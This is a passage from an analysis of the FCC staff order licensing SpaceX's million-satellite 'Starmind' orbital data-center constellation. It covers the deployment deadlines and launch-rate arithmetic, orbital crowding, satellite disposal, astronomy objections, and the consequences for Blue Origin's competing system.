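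The FCC also did not accept that the plan was too speculative to license. It found that approval would serve the public interest by letting SpaceX "pioneer emergent technology that advances American leadership in space and artificial intelligence", as quoted in David's *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (2026). According to EconoTimes, the FCC added that the project could attract investment. Because the FCC counted novelty as a benefit, it was unlikely to refuse a license on the grounds that nobody had tried the idea before. This reasoning explains why the FCC wanted to let SpaceX try, but only the deadlines in the decision test whether SpaceX can launch a million satellites.

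Amazon also wanted the commissioners to decide the case themselves, but the FCC's staff approved the million satellites instead. The order is numbered DA 26-1273, and the FCC uses "DA", for delegated authority, for staff decisions. Commissioners' decisions have numbers beginning with "FCC", such as FCC 26-47, the July overhaul of the satellite rules. The commissioners themselves had voted on Amazon's much smaller system in 2020.

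Leaving the case to the staff was legal and faster than a commission vote. But Amazon reasonably argued that the case raised new questions, and the FCC's description of the result as the first of its kind supports that argument. Given chairman Carr's remarks in March, a vote might not have changed the outcome, but it would have required each commissioner to take a public position.

### Radio, orbits and competition

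The radio conditions address most of the interference concerns Amazon could have had, despite the gaps in SpaceX's antenna data. They benefit Amazon directly because its internet satellites also use the Ka-band.

In return, SpaceX takes on the risk that a satellite in trouble will have to stop transmitting if it interferes with service to another company's customers. SpaceX had offered to accept this risk when it applied.

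Amazon's larger worry about competition was that SpaceX would control access to low Earth orbit. The FCC did not treat this as a reason to refuse the license. The license's radio conditions keep SpaceX from shutting rivals out of the frequencies, but they do not affect how many satellites other companies can safely fly at the same altitudes. Competitors can cite SpaceX's March statement that it claimed no exclusive orbits, but that statement would be easier to enforce if the FCC had made it a term of the license, as Blue Origin had proposed.

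With the narrower altitude range, companies that want to fly between 1,002 and 2,000 km no longer have to plan around SpaceX's data centers, but crowding is worse below that. A million satellites spread evenly over the approved range would average almost 2,000 per kilometre of altitude, three times as many as over the original range. The satellites will be even more concentrated than that because SpaceX has to keep them at or near six altitudes.

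Fixed altitudes make collisions easier to avoid because other operators know which heights to stay away from. The twice-yearly reports should help the FCC notice if satellites fail more often than SpaceX expects. Neither measure solves the problem of scale that the Secure World Foundation raised when it warned in its comments that the existing safety limits "are not designed for million-satellite constellations".

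The deadlines in the SpaceX license require the company to have at least 100,000 satellites by 2035, whereas the phased approval that the foundation had recommended would have set a maximum. SpaceX can meet the deadline with a poor safety record, and the timetable does not require it to stop at 100,000 for a review.

### The deadlines and the launch rates they imply

SpaceX had asked for no deadlines, and Amazon wanted the FCC to refuse that request. The FCC set four deadlines, but on a much slower schedule than the rules in force when SpaceX applied. Those rules would have required half of the system by November 2032 and all of it by November 2035. The FCC instead used the schedule in the new rules for companies outside a processing round, which normally comes without a surety bond.

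The table shows how many satellites SpaceX would have to add in each period if it did no more than the license requires. Neenan's report on the order and *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* both give the final date. The comparison is with the 4,526 satellites launched worldwide in 2025. The last column assumes that each satellite weighs 3 tonnes and that a Starship carries 100 tonnes.

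| Deadline (25 November) | Satellites required | Added per year since the last deadline | Compared with 2025 | Starship flights per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 1 | – | – | – |
| 2035 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 11 times | 4 |
| 2038 | 500,000 | 133,000 | 29 times | 11 |
| 2040 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 55 times | 21 |

These rates don't include replacements. If each satellite lasts five years, as Amazon assumed, the first 100,000 would wear out between 2038 and 2040, and SpaceX would have to launch 300,000 a year in the last two years.

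Starting early would do little to spread out the launches. If satellites last five years, SpaceX must have launched every satellite working in November 2040 after November 2035. It would therefore have to launch an average of 200,000 satellites a year for those five years, however many it had launched before. Only longer-lasting satellites would lower that average, and a ten-year life would halve it.

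The world would launch satellites at that rate in 2034 if the number launched each year kept growing as fast as it did in 2025, but an industry very rarely grows that fast for nine years.

The early deadlines are the weak part of the timetable. SpaceX can keep its claim to the full million satellites until November 2035 with only one working satellite, which it could probably launch at any time once Starship is in regular service. Amazon had warned that other operators would have to plan around a system that might never exist, and the license allows that for nine years. By February 2032, Amazon must have deployed half of the 4,504 satellites that the FCC approved in February 2026, while SpaceX need not have launched any of its own.

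The terms differ because Amazon's satellites, unlike SpaceX's data centers, have a place in the order of spectrum priority. But room at each altitude is also limited, and SpaceX got the easier terms even though it has 222 times as many satellites as Amazon.

### If SpaceX falls short

If the FCC held SpaceX to the cap that Amazon had faced, and SpaceX had 60,000 working satellites in 2035, its license would shrink from a million satellites to 60,000. SpaceX would lose none of the satellites it had built, and its data-center system would still be larger than the one it plans for Starlink.

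The FCC may be more lenient, as it was in June when it suspended the spectrum priority of Amazon's late satellites instead of cutting the license. The agency could not repeat that penalty with SpaceX, which doesn't have spectrum priority. It would have to either cut the license or give SpaceX more time. Giving more time would be tempting if SpaceX had tens of thousands of satellites in orbit and customers who depended on them.

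The later deadlines are so demanding that SpaceX will probably miss at least one. The FCC's response may then determine how much of low Earth orbit SpaceX can keep claiming. Amazon would find it awkward to argue for strict enforcement because it has received a waiver itself.

### Old satellites

The FCC deferred a decision on SpaceX's request to exempt old satellites that had operated above 600 km from re-entry. Satellites above that altitude made up about four-fifths of the fleet in the version of the system SpaceX submitted in May, so the FCC has not yet approved the disposal plan for most of the system.

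The deferral allows Amazon to press its questions about the disposal orbits again. It is also the condition with the greatest practical effect, because SpaceX has to know how it will dispose of its satellites before it can finalize the design of their fuel tanks and engines.

If each satellite lasts five years, a full system would retire 200,000 a year. If the FCC refuses the exemption, all of them would have to re-enter the atmosphere, about 550 a day. About 440 of those would descend from above 600 km through the altitude of Amazon's internet satellites. If the FCC grants the exemption and SpaceX uses it for every satellite above 600 km, re-entries would fall to about 110 a day, but 160,000 retired satellites a year would go into other orbits.

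Both options have drawbacks for Amazon. It objected to the storage orbits because of the collision risk, but if SpaceX brought every satellite down, Amazon's own satellites would have to avoid much more traffic. Re-entries could also hurt people on the ground. The FCC's limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a falling satellite hurts someone. At that rate, 200,000 re-entries a year would mean about 20 casualties a year, so SpaceX would have to keep the risk from each satellite far below the limit.

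### Astronomy and the environment

The FCC held that it had no jurisdiction over effects on astronomy and the environment, Smith reported. It therefore dismissed the American Astronomical Society's main objections without deciding whether the satellites would harm research. The ruling has little bearing on Amazon's petition, which concentrated on collisions, launch access and missing information.

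The society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" and argued that the FCC should consider optical and infrared astronomy because no other licensing agency can. The Federal Aviation Administration licenses launches, but only the FCC reviews the whole constellation before it flies. If no agency is responsible for the effects of a million satellites on the night sky, SpaceX's promise to make them faint is voluntary.

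The ruling could also complicate the FCC's decision on disposal. SpaceX wanted to use other orbits for disposal partly because fewer satellites would burn up in the atmosphere. If the agency has no power over environmental effects, it probably could not count a cleaner atmosphere in SpaceX's favor. It would have to decide mainly on the risk of collisions, where SpaceX's case is weaker.

### Reactions and possible challenges

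Carr announced the decision on X as "a historic first" and wrote that Starmind "& competitor constellations" would extend America's lead in AI. In a separate statement, he said that it "opens a bold new frontier" for computing. Musk replied that the system would be a "great asset to America and the world". SpaceX's publicly traded shares rose only 1.3% that day, which suggests that investors had expected approval or did not think the license was worth much by itself.

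The order records opposition from Viasat, the American Astronomical Society and Amazon's subsidiary Kuiper Systems, according to EconoTimes. Each has 30 days to ask the commissioners to review the staff decision, and must do so before it can go to court. The thirtieth day is Christmas, so the period ends on 28 December. The license is in force in the meantime.

If Amazon filed a request for review, the commissioners would decide the matter, as Amazon wanted in March. Amazon would probably lose, since Carr has praised the approval and the commissioners adopted the new timetable unanimously in July. Amazon also has less reason to fight than it did in the spring, because it bought a stake in Blue Origin in December. A ruling that SpaceX's application was too incomplete to grant would endanger Blue Origin's application too.

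The astronomers and environmental groups can raise the clearer legal question of whether the FCC was wrong about its own powers. A court could decide that without judging the satellites' design.

### Consequences for Project Sunrise

David reported that the FCC said it would decide the other orbital data center applications "expeditiously according to the agency's regular procedures". Carr's mention of competitors suggests the same. The SpaceX order makes it likely that Blue Origin will get a license too, because if the FCC refused, it would have to explain why 51,600 satellites were unacceptable when a million were not. The most natural reason for treating the two systems differently is size, which favors Blue Origin because its system is smaller.

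If the FCC gives Blue Origin the same terms as SpaceX, Blue Origin will have to use its radios only for backup. It will probably also have to replace its altitude range of 500 to 1,800 km with a short list of altitudes, as SpaceX did.

Blue Origin benefits from SpaceX's move to lower orbits. About 60% of Blue Origin's altitude range is now above all of SpaceX's data centers, including the altitudes with constant sunlight, though satellites that high are harder to dispose of.

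Blue Origin needs no disposal exemption, but its application lacked a finished debris plan. The FCC got a collision analysis from SpaceX for part of its fleet before approving anything, so equal treatment would mean asking Blue Origin for at least as much. The agency could also issue a conditional grant under its new rules and accept the final debris plan after licensing.

If Blue Origin received a license in January 2027 with SpaceX's timetable, it would need one satellite by January 2034, 5,160 by 2036, 25,800 by 2039 and all 51,600 by 2041. If the current New Glenn flew 50 times a year and carried nothing else, Blue Origin could keep enough one-tonne satellites in orbit to meet the 2036 deadline, but not enough three-tonne ones. It would miss the 2039 deadline at either weight, even with the larger version of the rocket. Blue Origin would therefore need many more launches than US regulators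 are now considering, or another company's rockets.

The order does not settle how the two systems would share the orbits they both want. Between 500 and 1,002 km, Blue Origin will have to show that its satellites can avoid SpaceX's, most of which may not exist until the late 2030s. SpaceX will have a license with specific altitudes by then, and Blue Origin may have only a design. If SpaceX has launched few satellites by 2035, Blue Origin will have planned to avoid satellites that mostly do not exist. If it has kept to its schedule, the companies will need to agree on which satellite moves when two come too close. SpaceX has offered to share its plans with other operators, but the offer does not cover which satellite would move.
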